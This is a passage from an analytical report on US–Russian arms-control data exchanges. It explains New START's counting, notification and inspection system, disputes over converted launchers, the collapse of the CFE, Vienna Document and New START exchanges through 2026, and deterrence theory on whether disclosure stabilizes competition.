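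New START required the exchange. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010, four months after START I expired. The only other agreement limiting long-range weapons at the time was a two-page treaty of 2002, which had no agreed definitions, counting rules or verification measures. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), the two governments may have been counting different weapons towards the same limit. New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and set three limits for each side, which both had to meet by 5 February 2018:

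- 700 deployed missiles and nuclear-capable bombers
- 800 missile launchers and nuclear-capable bombers, whether deployed or not
- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers

A launcher is a silo, a mobile launch vehicle or a submarine's launch tube. An empty silo counts towards the limit of 800 but not the limit of 700.

### What changed after START I

New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START I assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. In March 2021 the United States declared 1,357 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) estimates that about 909 of them were on 200 Trident II submarine missiles, an average of four to five each. START I counted eight warheads for each Trident II, so the same missiles would have counted as 1,600 warheads. The new rule also explains most of the apparent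 drop in the American total from 5,576 in January 2009 to 1,800 in February 2011.

The new count is more accurate but harder to check. Two missiles of the same type can carry different numbers of warheads, and a maintenance crew can change either number without a flight test, so inspectors have to check the missiles in person.

Each bomber counts as one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists says this makes the totals slightly too high, because neither side's bombers normally carry weapons. The Deep Cuts Commission says it makes them too low, because bombs and cruise missiles for the bombers are stored at their air bases. Counting those weapons would bring each side's total to between 1,600 and 1,750.

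New START extended START I's unique identifiers from mobile land-based missiles to every long-range missile and heavy bomber, but the Congressional Research Service describes its verification system as less costly and complex than START I's. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, such as storage depots and test ranges. START I had allowed 15 a year just to check updated data. New START also had no permanent monitors at missile factories.

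The telemetry exchange shrank the most, from almost every test flight under START I to at most five launches a year under New START. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that oversaw the treaty, decided the exact number and set it at one launch for each side every year from 2012 to 2019. The reduction mattered less than it would have under START I, because New START did not limit throw-weight and inspectors could count warheads directly.

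### One missile, from the factory to the inspection

Suppose in 2015 Russia builds a Yars, a land-based missile that can carry several warheads. The factory marks an identifier on the missile's first stage and copies it onto the canister that holds the missile. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, Russia can use its own marking technology and choose the mark's size, but it can never change the identifier. When the missile enters service, Russia also copies the identifier onto the launcher or near it, where inspectors can read it.

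Russia has 48 hours to report that a missile has left the factory, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The form for this, which the Defense Department reproduces along with the others, records the missile's type and identifier, the factory and the date. Every message has a reference number. For example, RNC/SOA 15-0412/9 would be Russia's 412th message of 2015, sent on form 9, the one for missiles leaving a factory.

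When the missile moves to a base and goes into a launcher, Russia has five days to send form 3, which lists the missile's identifier, its new location and launcher, the date, and the number of such missiles now at the base. The form also cites any earlier message about the same move, so the Americans can trace the missile back to the factory. As under START I, the next six-monthly update has to agree with these notices. If a base had 27 deployed missiles on 1 March and Russia then reported three arrivals and one departure, the update should list 29 on 1 September.

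Form 3 has no line for the number of warheads on the missile. The six-monthly data include warhead totals, but the Americans learn the number on a particular missile only by visiting its base. *The Importance of the New START Treaty* (Vaddi, 2019) explains that Russia gets 32 hours' notice before an inspection team lands but does not know which base the team will visit. The inspectors name the base within four hours of landing.

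At the base, the escorts give the inspectors a list of every deployed missile there, with its location and number of warheads. Suppose this Yars is listed with four warheads. The inspectors may choose one missile from the list, and if they choose this one, they read its identifier and count its warheads. The Russians can cover the warheads to hide their design, but each must have its own cover, so the inspectors can still check whether there are four.

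Russia therefore had to commit to a warhead count for every missile at the base before it knew which one the Americans would check. The negotiators allowed only one check per visit because opening every missile would have severely disrupted the base.

### The odds of catching a false entry

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a country's deployed missiles carry more warheads than the lists say. A missile chosen at random has a chance of 1 − *f* of being correctly listed. If inspectors check *n* missiles, the chance that all of them are correctly listed is about (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is about:

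1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The treaty allows ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, so *n* is at most 10 in one year and 50 in five years. The table applies the formula to an imaginary force of 400 missiles.

| Share with false entries | Missiles with false entries | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance of discovery in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 20 | 40% | 92% |
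| 10% | 40 | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 80 | 89% | Over 99.9% |

With ten checks a year, a country that hid three extra warheads on each of four missiles would probably go undetected for years, but the 12 extra warheads would hardly change the balance between two forces of this size. To gain 120 warheads, or 8 per cent of the limit, it would have to put three extra on each of 40 missiles, and it would then have about a two-in-three chance of being caught in the first year.

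The formula is approximate because it allows inspectors to pick the same missile twice, but this matters less than its other simplifications. For 40 false entries among 400, the formula gives 65.1 per cent for one year, while the exact figure is 65.6.

Some of the ten inspections go to bomber bases, where there are no missiles to open. If only six go to missile bases, the chance of finding one of the 40 false entries in a year falls from 65 to 47 per cent. The choice of what to inspect is also not random. Inspectors cannot visit a submarine at sea, so a cheat might put the extra warheads on one and remove them before it returned. But inspectors can use intelligence to pick a suspicious base, which improves their odds.

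The formula also covers only missiles on the list, so a secret missile at a secret site would never be in the sample. INF inspectors could not find the SS-23s in Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria for the same reason. The identifiers help a little, because a missile with no recorded number would be evidence of cheating wherever it was found.

An accurate count of deployed warheads also does not rule out a larger number the next year. New START did not limit warheads in storage, and both countries could have loaded them onto their missiles in a crisis. In 2021 Russia declared 1,456 deployed warheads, while the Federation of American Scientists estimated Russia's whole stockpile at 4,497.

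Finally, a 65 per cent chance of discovery deters only a government that minds being caught. The Deep Cuts Commission reports that both sides thought the risk was enough to discourage cheating, which was reasonable in 2010, when both wanted the treaty to last.

### Eleven years of figures

The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that each side made all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011. Both did the same every year through 2019, for a combined 324 inspections in nine years. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, each side made two more in 2020 before the pandemic stopped them, for a final total of 328.

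The United States and Russia had exchanged more than 14,700 notifications by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association, and more than 25,000 by February 2023, an average of five or six a day. Many were routine, since even an inspection plane's flight plan had its own notification form. The State Department (2023) says most notifications were meant to help each side verify the other's compliance, "especially in combination with on-site inspections".

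The table gives the declared totals on five dates. The 2011 figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*.

| Date | US warheads | US deployed missiles and bombers | US launchers and bombers, all | Russian warheads | Russian deployed missiles and bombers | Russian launchers and bombers, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,124 | 1,537 | 521 | 865 |
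| September 2014 | 1,642 | 794 | 912 | 1,643 | 528 | 911 |
| February 2018 | 1,350 | 652 | 800 | 1,444 | 527 | 779 |
| March 2021 | 1,357 | 651 | 800 | 1,456 | 517 | 767 |
| September 2022 | 1,420 | 659 | 800 | 1,549 | 540 | 759 |

Russia was already below two of the three limits when the treaty took effect, so most of the reductions were American. Some critics had said in 2010 that Russia would probably reduce its forces with or without a treaty. It is unclear from the figures whether they were right, because Russia also had room to build up, and for a while it did. By September 2016 it had 1,796 deployed warheads, 246 more than the limit. This was legal because the limit did not apply until 2018, and Russia was below it by then.

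Short-term changes in warhead totals are easy to misread. Russia's total fell by 100 in the six months to March 2020, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) attributes to missiles going in and out of maintenance and to work on new systems. The American total fell by 100 in the six months to March 2021 for similar reasons, then rose by 158 over the following year. A reader with only the public totals might have taken that rise for a build-up, but the Russian government could also see from the notifications which launchers had returned to service.

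The figures were useful in public debate too. American officials often said that Russia was enlarging its nuclear arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists replied in 2021 that the long-range forces covered by the treaty had not grown, and that Russia had 134 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than the United States. The officials could still have been right about shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. During the missile gap, nobody outside the Soviet government had comparable figures.

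### What satellites could not show

The Deep Cuts Commission thinks either side could check the limit of 800 with high confidence using satellites alone, and perhaps the limit of 700 with somewhat less confidence. It thinks the limit on warheads would be the hardest to check this way.

Vaddi, then at the Carnegie Endowment, told Congress in 2019 that notifications and inspections were "uniquely useful" for learning how many warheads were on missiles and for confirming that weapons listed as non-deployed were out of service. The inspections also let American officers watch operations at Russian nuclear bases and talk to their staff. In November 2019, Russia had to exhibit its new Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target after a missile releases it. American inspectors could photograph and measure it before it entered service.

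General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, said that "nothing" could replace the ability to look at something directly. His successor, Admiral Charles Richard, told senators that without the treaty's data and inspections, the intelligence agencies would probably have to change their priorities and investments. That might mean using some of the satellites that monitor China, Iran or North Korea to monitor Russia instead.

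These officials had access to the data, but their testimony is limited evidence. Vaddi was arguing for an extension of the treaty, and none of them described a case in which an inspection had corrected an American estimate, perhaps because the detailed data were confidential. Their claim about warheads is the most convincing because there is evidence for it beyond their word. After nearly three years without inspections, the State Department could say only that Russia was "likely" under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Even the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, which proposes relying on satellites in a future agreement, would bring back the notifications.

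The treaty also let either government demand an explanation of a suspected violation and required the other to respond, as Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, noted in her Senate testimony. Russia used this right as well.

### Fifty-six tubes and forty-one bombers

In February 2018 both governments announced that they had met the limits. The United States had 800 launchers and bombers, but Russia objected to how it had reached that number. The Americans had stopped counting 41 B-52H bombers and 56 launch tubes (four on each of their 14 Trident submarines) after converting them so that they could not use nuclear weapons. They had also left out four silos used for training. If all 101 had counted, the American total would have been 901.

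Both sides agreed on how many tubes and bombers the Americans had converted, but disagreed about whether the conversions were good enough. The analyst Pavel Podvig explains on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018) that the US Navy had bolted the tube covers shut and removed the gas generators that push the missiles out. Russia complained that the navy could reverse this. The Americans replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be permanent, and that Russian inspectors could always check that the tubes were still out of use.

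The treaty requires that the other party be able to "confirm the results of the conversion". If the results are ambiguous, the converting party has to demonstrate them, but the treaty does not specify what happens if the other party remains unconvinced. Podvig at first thought that Russia was probably right and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. He softened this view after learning that the treaty's protocol lists several acceptable procedures and that a party may use any one of them. He also understood that the drafters had avoided stricter rules partly because Russia had complained about the cost of converting and destroying launchers under START I.

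The treaty's wording favored the American position, but Russia's concern was reasonable. The limit on non-deployed launchers is meant to stop a country from expanding its forces quickly after leaving the treaty, and tubes that its navy can reopen would help it do so. Richard, by then retired, made the same point in February 2026, as the treaty was about to expire. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), he told senators that he would give "the highest priority" to removing the four covers on each submarine.

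Russia's case on the training silos was weaker. The treaty counts only "full-scale" training launchers, and these silos could not launch a missile. But the United States had declared the same silos under START I, so it owed Russia an explanation. Podvig thought a visit would easily settle the matter, since one of the bases had once offered the public a tour of its training silo.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission normally met twice a year in Geneva, where the two delegations discussed the conversions without reaching a public settlement. Podvig heard that in 2017 they considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but they did not issue one. Military.com's *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019) describes an unsigned letter in which Russia told members of Congress that the dispute could hurt talks on extending the treaty.

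A Russian official had said in 2018 that Moscow would discuss an extension only after the United States returned to full compliance. But by December 2020 President Putin was asking for an unconditional extension, and the two governments agreed to one early in 2021 without resolving the dispute. Russia evidently cared more about keeping the treaty than about the 101 launchers.

The two sides eventually worked out extra procedures for checking the submarine tubes, but not the bombers. In June 2023, the United States said Russia could use these procedures once it resumed full implementation of the treaty, which Russia had suspended four months earlier.

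## How the exchanges stopped, 2007–2026

New START's data exchange was the last of the large ones to stop. Russia had stopped sharing data under the CFE Treaty in 2007, and it stopped under the Vienna Document a few weeks before it suspended New START. By the end of 2026, Russia no longer gave the United States a regular count of any of its nuclear or conventional forces.

### Sixteen years of leaving the CFE Treaty

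Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty took effect on 12 December 2007, three days before the next annual exchange was due. Russia stopped sending data and accepting inspections. It repeated its complaints about NATO's enlargement, the unratified adapted treaty and the flank limits, and objected to American plans to station troops in Bulgaria and Romania.

For four years the NATO members kept sending Russia their figures in the hope that it would return to the exchange. In November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop, and its allies did the same. They continued to exchange data with the other parties, and the United States offered to tell Russia voluntarily about any significant change in American forces in Europe. Russia had little reason to return while it received the figures without sending its own, but it did not return after they stopped either.

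Russia left the treaty altogether on 7 November 2023, citing Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's application. The same day, the NATO members that belonged to the treaty announced that they would suspend it for as long as necessary. They argued they could not go on observing a treaty Russia had abandoned.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The United States had accused Russia of deploying a cruise missile, the 9M729, that flew further than the treaty allowed, but routine inspections had stopped in 2001. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch container near Moscow. American officials did not attend, because seeing the container would not show them how far the missile could fly.

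### The Vienna Document without Russia

Russia sent its last annual military figures under the Vienna Document on 15 December 2021, according to the US State Department (2025), ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine. On 16 January 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, head of the Russian delegation in Vienna, wrote that Russia would not provide any for 2023. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023), his reasons were that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia, that Ukraine had declared it would not take part in the exchange, and that any Russian report would "for sure end up in the hands of" both countries.

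Gavrilov's concern about Ukraine was reasonable, because an enemy can use a brigade's location to target it, and a state cannot send a list to more than fifty governments and expect to keep it from one of them. But Western states faced the same problem. In *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*, Rosa-Hernández (2023) notes that Belarus could pass Western figures on to Russia, yet Western states still submitted theirs for 2023. Gavrilov's reasons also cannot explain why Russia had closed its territory to inspectors a year earlier, before the invasion that prompted the Czech decision.

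According to Rosa-Hernández, Russia refused to answer Ukraine's questions during the build-up of spring 2021 but still let Swiss inspectors into Voronezh and Belgorod, two regions near the Ukrainian border. In January 2022 it turned down a Latvian request for an inspection. That refusal was perhaps a better warning than the unanswered questions, since Russia had ignored the questions both times.

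Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, gave a broader reason in August 2022. Without trust, he said, verification "actually becomes a source of intelligence information". Khrushchev had objected to Open Skies on similar grounds, although Russia accepted inspections for more than thirty years in between.

Most other states still take part. Mamul.am, an Armenian news site, repeats an Arms Control Association count of 50 states that had provided information by February 2023, four of them late. The count is generous, because two of those four were Ukraine and Armenia. Ukraine had said it would not take part. Armenia, according to the State Department, had only announced a delay of unspecified length and had sent no annual data since December 2019.

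The State Department found that Russia, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan were missing from the December 2024 exchange. Not all of them were hiding something from a rival. Uzbekistan had sent nothing since 2003, and Kyrgyzstan was not connected to the network that carries the messages. Turkmenistan had recently begun to submit its reports. A year later, the German Federal Foreign Office still reported many visits and other measures outside Russia, but said that Armenia and Azerbaijan were only partly implementing the document, although the State Department had found no fault with Azerbaijan for 2024.

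Armenia, Poland, Russia and Tajikistan also still had an official COVID-19 pause on inspectors' visits at the end of 2024, though Poland and Tajikistan made exceptions.

### Belarus sends its notices

Belarus behaved differently from Russia. The State Department found that in 2022 it had failed to give accurate notice of the Russian forces gathering on its soil, invite observers, or consult its Baltic neighbours in good faith. Lithuania acknowledged at the time that Belarus had answered questions politely, but the answers did not mention the coming invasion of Ukraine. According to Pozirk's *Belarusian general urges Warsaw to let Belarusian military inspectors visit Poland*, Belarus then suspended cooperation, and between 2020 and early 2025 it reported only one verification visit, by Serbian officers in June 2024.

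By 2025 Belarus was sending more notices than the Vienna Document required. In February it voluntarily told the other states about a snap exercise, including its purpose and the number of troops, according to *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025), from the state news agency BelTA. A Belarusian general proposed mutual inspections with Poland up to 80 kilometres on either side of the border. BelTA (2025) also reported that Belarus sent the details of Zapad 2025, its joint exercise with Russia in September, on 31 July and invited observers from every participating state.

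American officers were among the observers. They could see only the part of the exercise held in Belarus, which involved about 7,000 troops according to Belarus. Putin said 100,000 took part in the whole exercise. The State Department found no new Belarusian breaches in 2024 but regarded the 2022 breaches as unresolved. Since 2022, Belarus's neighbours have had good reason to assume that its notices describe only what it is willing to let them see.

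Russia has meanwhile ruled out an independent role for the OSCE in any future control of conventional arms. Yulia Zhdanova, who now leads the Russian delegation in Vienna, stated this position in December 2026. Sputnik's *日丹诺娃：俄罗斯质疑欧安组织参与军控机制* (2026) reports that she was rejecting suggestions that the OSCE might verify an agreement. She cited Russia's experience with the OSCE monitoring mission that worked in Ukraine until 2022.

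### How New START came apart

New START was first interrupted in March 2020, when the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic. They continued to exchange data and notifications. The United States declined to renew the pause in June 2022, and in August it told Russia it intended to send an inspection team. Russia promptly exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from flying to the United States.

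The Bilateral Consultative Commission, which existed to settle practical disputes of this kind, was due to meet in Egypt that November, but Russia called the meeting off. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia first called this a postponement and later refused to set a new date because of American words and actions over Ukraine. In January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in breach of the treaty. The Russian ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, replied that the situation was "a direct result of the hybrid war unleashed by the West", according to Bloomberg.

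President Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023. He accused Western specialists of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and said it was absurd for the same countries to ask to inspect Russian defence sites. Two months earlier, Ukraine had struck the base at Engels, which was open to American inspectors under the treaty. No American inspector had been there for years, and satellites can photograph bombers parked in the open, so the inspections had probably helped Ukraine little. But the transparency–security trade-off had become worse for Russia, because the United States was now arming a country that was bombing Russia's nuclear bases.

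Russia also made demands that no inspection procedure could have met. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and to bring Britain and France into arms talks. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) adds that he complained that the West sought Russia's "strategic defeat". The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) later mentioned American missile defences and unspecified American breaches. But the ministry conceded that the treaty had basically fulfilled its functions, discouraged an arms race and provided predictability. Russia promised to keep to the three numerical limits until the treaty expired.

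The United States called the suspension legally invalid and then withheld its own information in stages. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes these steps as lawful countermeasures intended to bring Russia back into compliance. The table shows when each part of the exchange stopped.

| Part of the exchange | Russia | United States |
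|---|---|---|
| Inspections (paused by both in March 2020) | Refused from August 2022 | Barred Russian inspectors from June 2023 |
| Six-monthly data | Last sent for 1 September 2022 | Last sent for 1 September 2022 |
| Notifications | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Data from missile tests | Stopped after the suspension | Stopped in June 2023 |

For three months, therefore, the United States kept notifying Russia of changes in its missiles and launchers but received nothing in return. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrews to enforce the ban on inspections.

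The two sides last exchanged data in September 2022, although Teasdale (2023), in *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension*, gives March 2022 as Russia's last exchange. In October 2022 TASS (2022) quoted the Russian Foreign Ministry as saying that the parties had exchanged notifications of their totals that September. The figures had changed since March, with Russia's declared deployed warheads rising from 1,474 to 1,549 and the American total falling from 1,515 to 1,420. The next set would have described forces as of 1 March 2023, but Russia sent formal notice of its suspension the day before.

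Teasdale wrote about an odd consequence of the American response. In May 2023 the United States published its totals for 1 March while withholding the official data update from Moscow. This put pressure on Russia to publish its own totals, but it did not.

### What the State Department could no longer confirm

The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, lists eliminated American missiles down to each rocket stage. It gives no totals or reductions for Russia because the department had no declared figures to report.

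The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but it could not say whether Russia had complied. It thought Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Russia's last declaration had been one warhead below that limit, so adding warheads to a single missile could have put it over.

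The report also explains why American satellites could not settle the matter. Analysts had learned from notifications when a missile went into storage or a submarine went into long-term maintenance, which removed its warheads from the count. Without notifications, new totals or inspections, they had to start from the September 2022 figures and estimate later changes from what they could see from outside.

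The department conceded that even full implementation "would not have eliminated all uncertainty" about the exact number. It also found that Russia's conduct did not threaten American security. Russia repeated in December 2024 that it was observing the limits, but declined to discuss the American concerns or provide information that might ease them.

The Biden administration proposed new talks in June 2023, without preconditions. Russia rejected the proposal in a diplomatic note, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. Russia called the American ideas "completely inappropriate and absolutely untimely", given the state of relations and the conflict over Ukraine.

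### Keeping limits that nobody could check

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after it expired, if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". The offer covered the treaty's three limits but did not restore data exchanges, notifications or inspections. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It could not be extended again, because its text allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

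Russia's position afterwards was ambiguous. Its Foreign Ministry declared that neither party was bound by any obligation and that both were free to choose their next steps. Six days later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports both this promise and the American response. Lavrov's condition is hard to apply because Russia can no longer see an official count of American warheads. It can watch silos and submarines from space, but the United States could put more warheads on them without building new missiles.

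American experts disagreed about whether to accept the offer. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026), Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, argued that Trump had been right to refuse it. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster. Both positions depend on how many warheads Russia could load and how quickly. A pledge without data would at least have given each government a reason to wait, but it would not have provided evidence that the other was waiting.

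The Trump administration wanted a different treaty that would cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage. In Abu Dhabi, Russian and American officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding on the old limits, which the Kremlin confirmed and Washington did not. New Strategy Center's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) records that the two countries resumed a high-level military dialogue that month, but none of these talks restored an exchange of data.

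On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They offered no figures, and according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks.

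The most hopeful sign was that Xi's published statement did not repeat China's long-standing demand that the United States and Russia make deep nuclear cuts before China would negotiate. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the three countries have held nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results, and that no negotiations on limits were under way in any format.

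### The exchanges that survived

The 1988 agreement on missile launches outlasted New START. When Russia suspended the treaty, it announced that it would continue to give notice of long-range launches. A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, caused some alarm in March 2023 by saying that all notifications had stopped, but the next day he confirmed that the 1988 agreement still applied. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* records that when the United States cut off the daily treaty messages in June 2023, it was still announcing missile launches and major nuclear exercises under separate agreements. Pacific Forum reported that both governments still observed the 1988 agreement in 2026.

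Russia has even used the channel to give a warning that the agreement probably did not require. On 21 November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement covers only long-range missiles, but Russia told the United States about the launch roughly half an hour beforehand through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. It evidently did not want American radar operators to mistake the missile for something worse.

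The launch notification agreement lasted largely because the country firing the missile needs the other side to believe its message, since it would be the first to suffer from a false alarm. Notice of a test also reveals little about the size of a country's force. And because the agreement was separate from New START, Russia could suspend the treaty without affecting it. New START's six-monthly lists had none of these advantages. They mainly benefited the government receiving them, and Russia evidently thought it could do without the American ones.

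India and Pakistan have kept up an exchange through worse relations. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites with their latitude and longitude. The lists cover reactors, fuel plants and other facilities that hold significant radioactive material, but not warheads or missile bases. In May 2025 they fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, but they still exchanged the lists on 1 January 2026, for the thirty-fifth time.

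Disclosing a site in this exchange is meant to protect it rather than expose it to attack, because each country has promised not to attack the sites on the other's list. Each country would also suffer if fallout from a damaged reactor drifted across the border, and most of the sites are too large to hide. But the exchange is a modest achievement, because the lists are confidential and neither country inspects the other's sites. Each government reportedly left a uranium enrichment plant off its first list.

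### Estimates and plans after the data stopped

Outside analysts still publish estimates of Russia's forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that in early 2025 Russia had about 870 warheads on land-based missiles and 640 on submarines, with perhaps another 200 weapons at bomber bases. The land-based and submarine warheads total about 1,510, which is close to what Russia last declared. This is only weak evidence that Russia kept its promise, because the analysts used the last declarations as one of their starting points. The Deep Cuts Commission expected confidence about deployed warheads to decline without notifications and inspections, and each change of missile or submarine since 2022 has made the old figures less useful.

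The uncertainty is still far smaller than it was in 1960. In January 2025, more than two years after the last exchange, American officials thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads during parts of 2024. During the missile gap, American officials overestimated the number of Soviet launchers by a factor of at least 35. Satellites account for most of the difference, but analysts had also learned much about how Russia operates its forces from twelve years of treaty data.

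American planning shows some signs of change. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to convert submarine launch tubes so that they could carry missiles again, and barred the navy from committing the money before March 2026, just after the treaty's expiry. Russia had called the closure of these tubes reversible. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in Geneva that the United States had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" it could use if the president directed it to.

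Neither step shows that missing data caused a build-up. The treaty's limits were ending along with its data exchanges, and American officials gave China's expansion as a main reason for wanting more options. More specific evidence of worst-case planning would be a wider range of estimates of Russian warheads, with the United States sizing its forces to the top of that range. The range in the State Department's published estimate had not widened much by January 2025. But the department made that estimate while Russia was still promising to respect a legal limit that no longer exists.

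## Does disclosure stabilize competition? The arguments and the evidence

It is too early to tell from the years since 2022 how useful the data exchanges were, but supporters of arms control are often confident of their value. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, treats it as settled that New START, the INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members photograph one another's territory from the air, "stabilized East-West competition". But three of those four treaties also limited weapons, so even if the claim is true, it does not show what disclosure contributed.

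### The case for telling a rival

The theory took shape around Boston in 1960, among researchers looking for something more attainable than disarmament. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin summed it up in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) quotes the three aims they set: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to make the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and to limit the violence if war comes. Even enemies could agree that a false alarm would hurt them both, and each might hold back if it knew the other was doing the same.

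Schelling had argued this at more length in the 1960 *Arms Control* issue of the journal *Daedalus*. New weapons, he wrote, had increased the advantage of striking first, cut the time for decisions and left each side less able to predict what the other had or would have. Both would therefore be safer if striking first became less attractive. He insisted that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He wrote that ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages, drunk from the same glass and swapped spies to give each court authentic information about the other.

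Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that want only to be safe can end up arming against each other. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make its neighbours less secure. Jervis compared the states' situation to that of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to.

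Some invented scores show how much confidence a state needs. Suppose restraint by both sides is worth 4 to each, arming while the other holds back is worth 3, arming together is worth 2, and holding back while the other arms is worth 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above one half. If being caught unarmed would be a catastrophe, worth −6 instead of 1, the state will hold back only when *p* is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. A state that is more afraid of being caught unarmed therefore needs more evidence of its rival's restraint.

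Jervis thought inspection could help by relieving immediate worries and warning of later dangers, but he added that even perfect inspection could not stop a rival from becoming aggressive in the future. Inspection also does little by itself when a state would rather arm whatever its rival does, as in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does best by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Disclosure then helps only if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other, so that a state caught cheating loses something later.

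Jervis recommended breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other defects. A data exchange every six months divides the bargain in this way, and the United States gave away little when it continued to notify Russia for three months after Russia had stopped.

### Four ways it could work

Disclosure can reduce weapons orders most directly by narrowing one side's range of estimates of the other's forces. A worst-case planner buys enough to counter the highest estimate, so a declaration saves money only if the planner believes it enough to lower that estimate. The troop figures that the Warsaw Pact declared in 1976 did not have this effect, because NATO could not check them and kept using its own.

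Disclosure can also give earlier warning of an attack, or show that none is coming. Jervis observed that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable state has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Advance notice of an exercise or a missile test gives a state some of the same time to wait. Such notices are mostly useful when the sender is honest, because a government planning a surprise attack will send a false one or none at all.

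A baseline makes cheating easier to see because inspectors and satellite analysts can check what they find against it. A photograph of thirty tanks in a forest proves very little if nobody has said where the tanks should be, but it is evidence of a false declaration if their owner has declared that there are none in that district. This is probably the best-founded of the four benefits, since it does not depend on the other side's good intentions.

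The last benefit is routine contact, which lets officials ask why a number has changed. Schelling worried that rivals would misread each other's purposes. A government might spend heavily on protecting its missiles so that it never has to fire them in a hurry, and the other side might see only a rising military budget. Regular meetings let officials explain such spending, but they are easy to cancel. Russia called off a meeting of the New START commission in 2022, when the two sides had more to discuss than usual.

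*Arms Races and Cooperation* (World Politics, 1985) lists deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control among the reasons arms races are hard to slow. A list of missiles mainly addresses imperfect intelligence. A state also needs inspections to deal with misrepresentation, and probably meetings to deal with problems of interpretation.

### An illustration with 500 missiles

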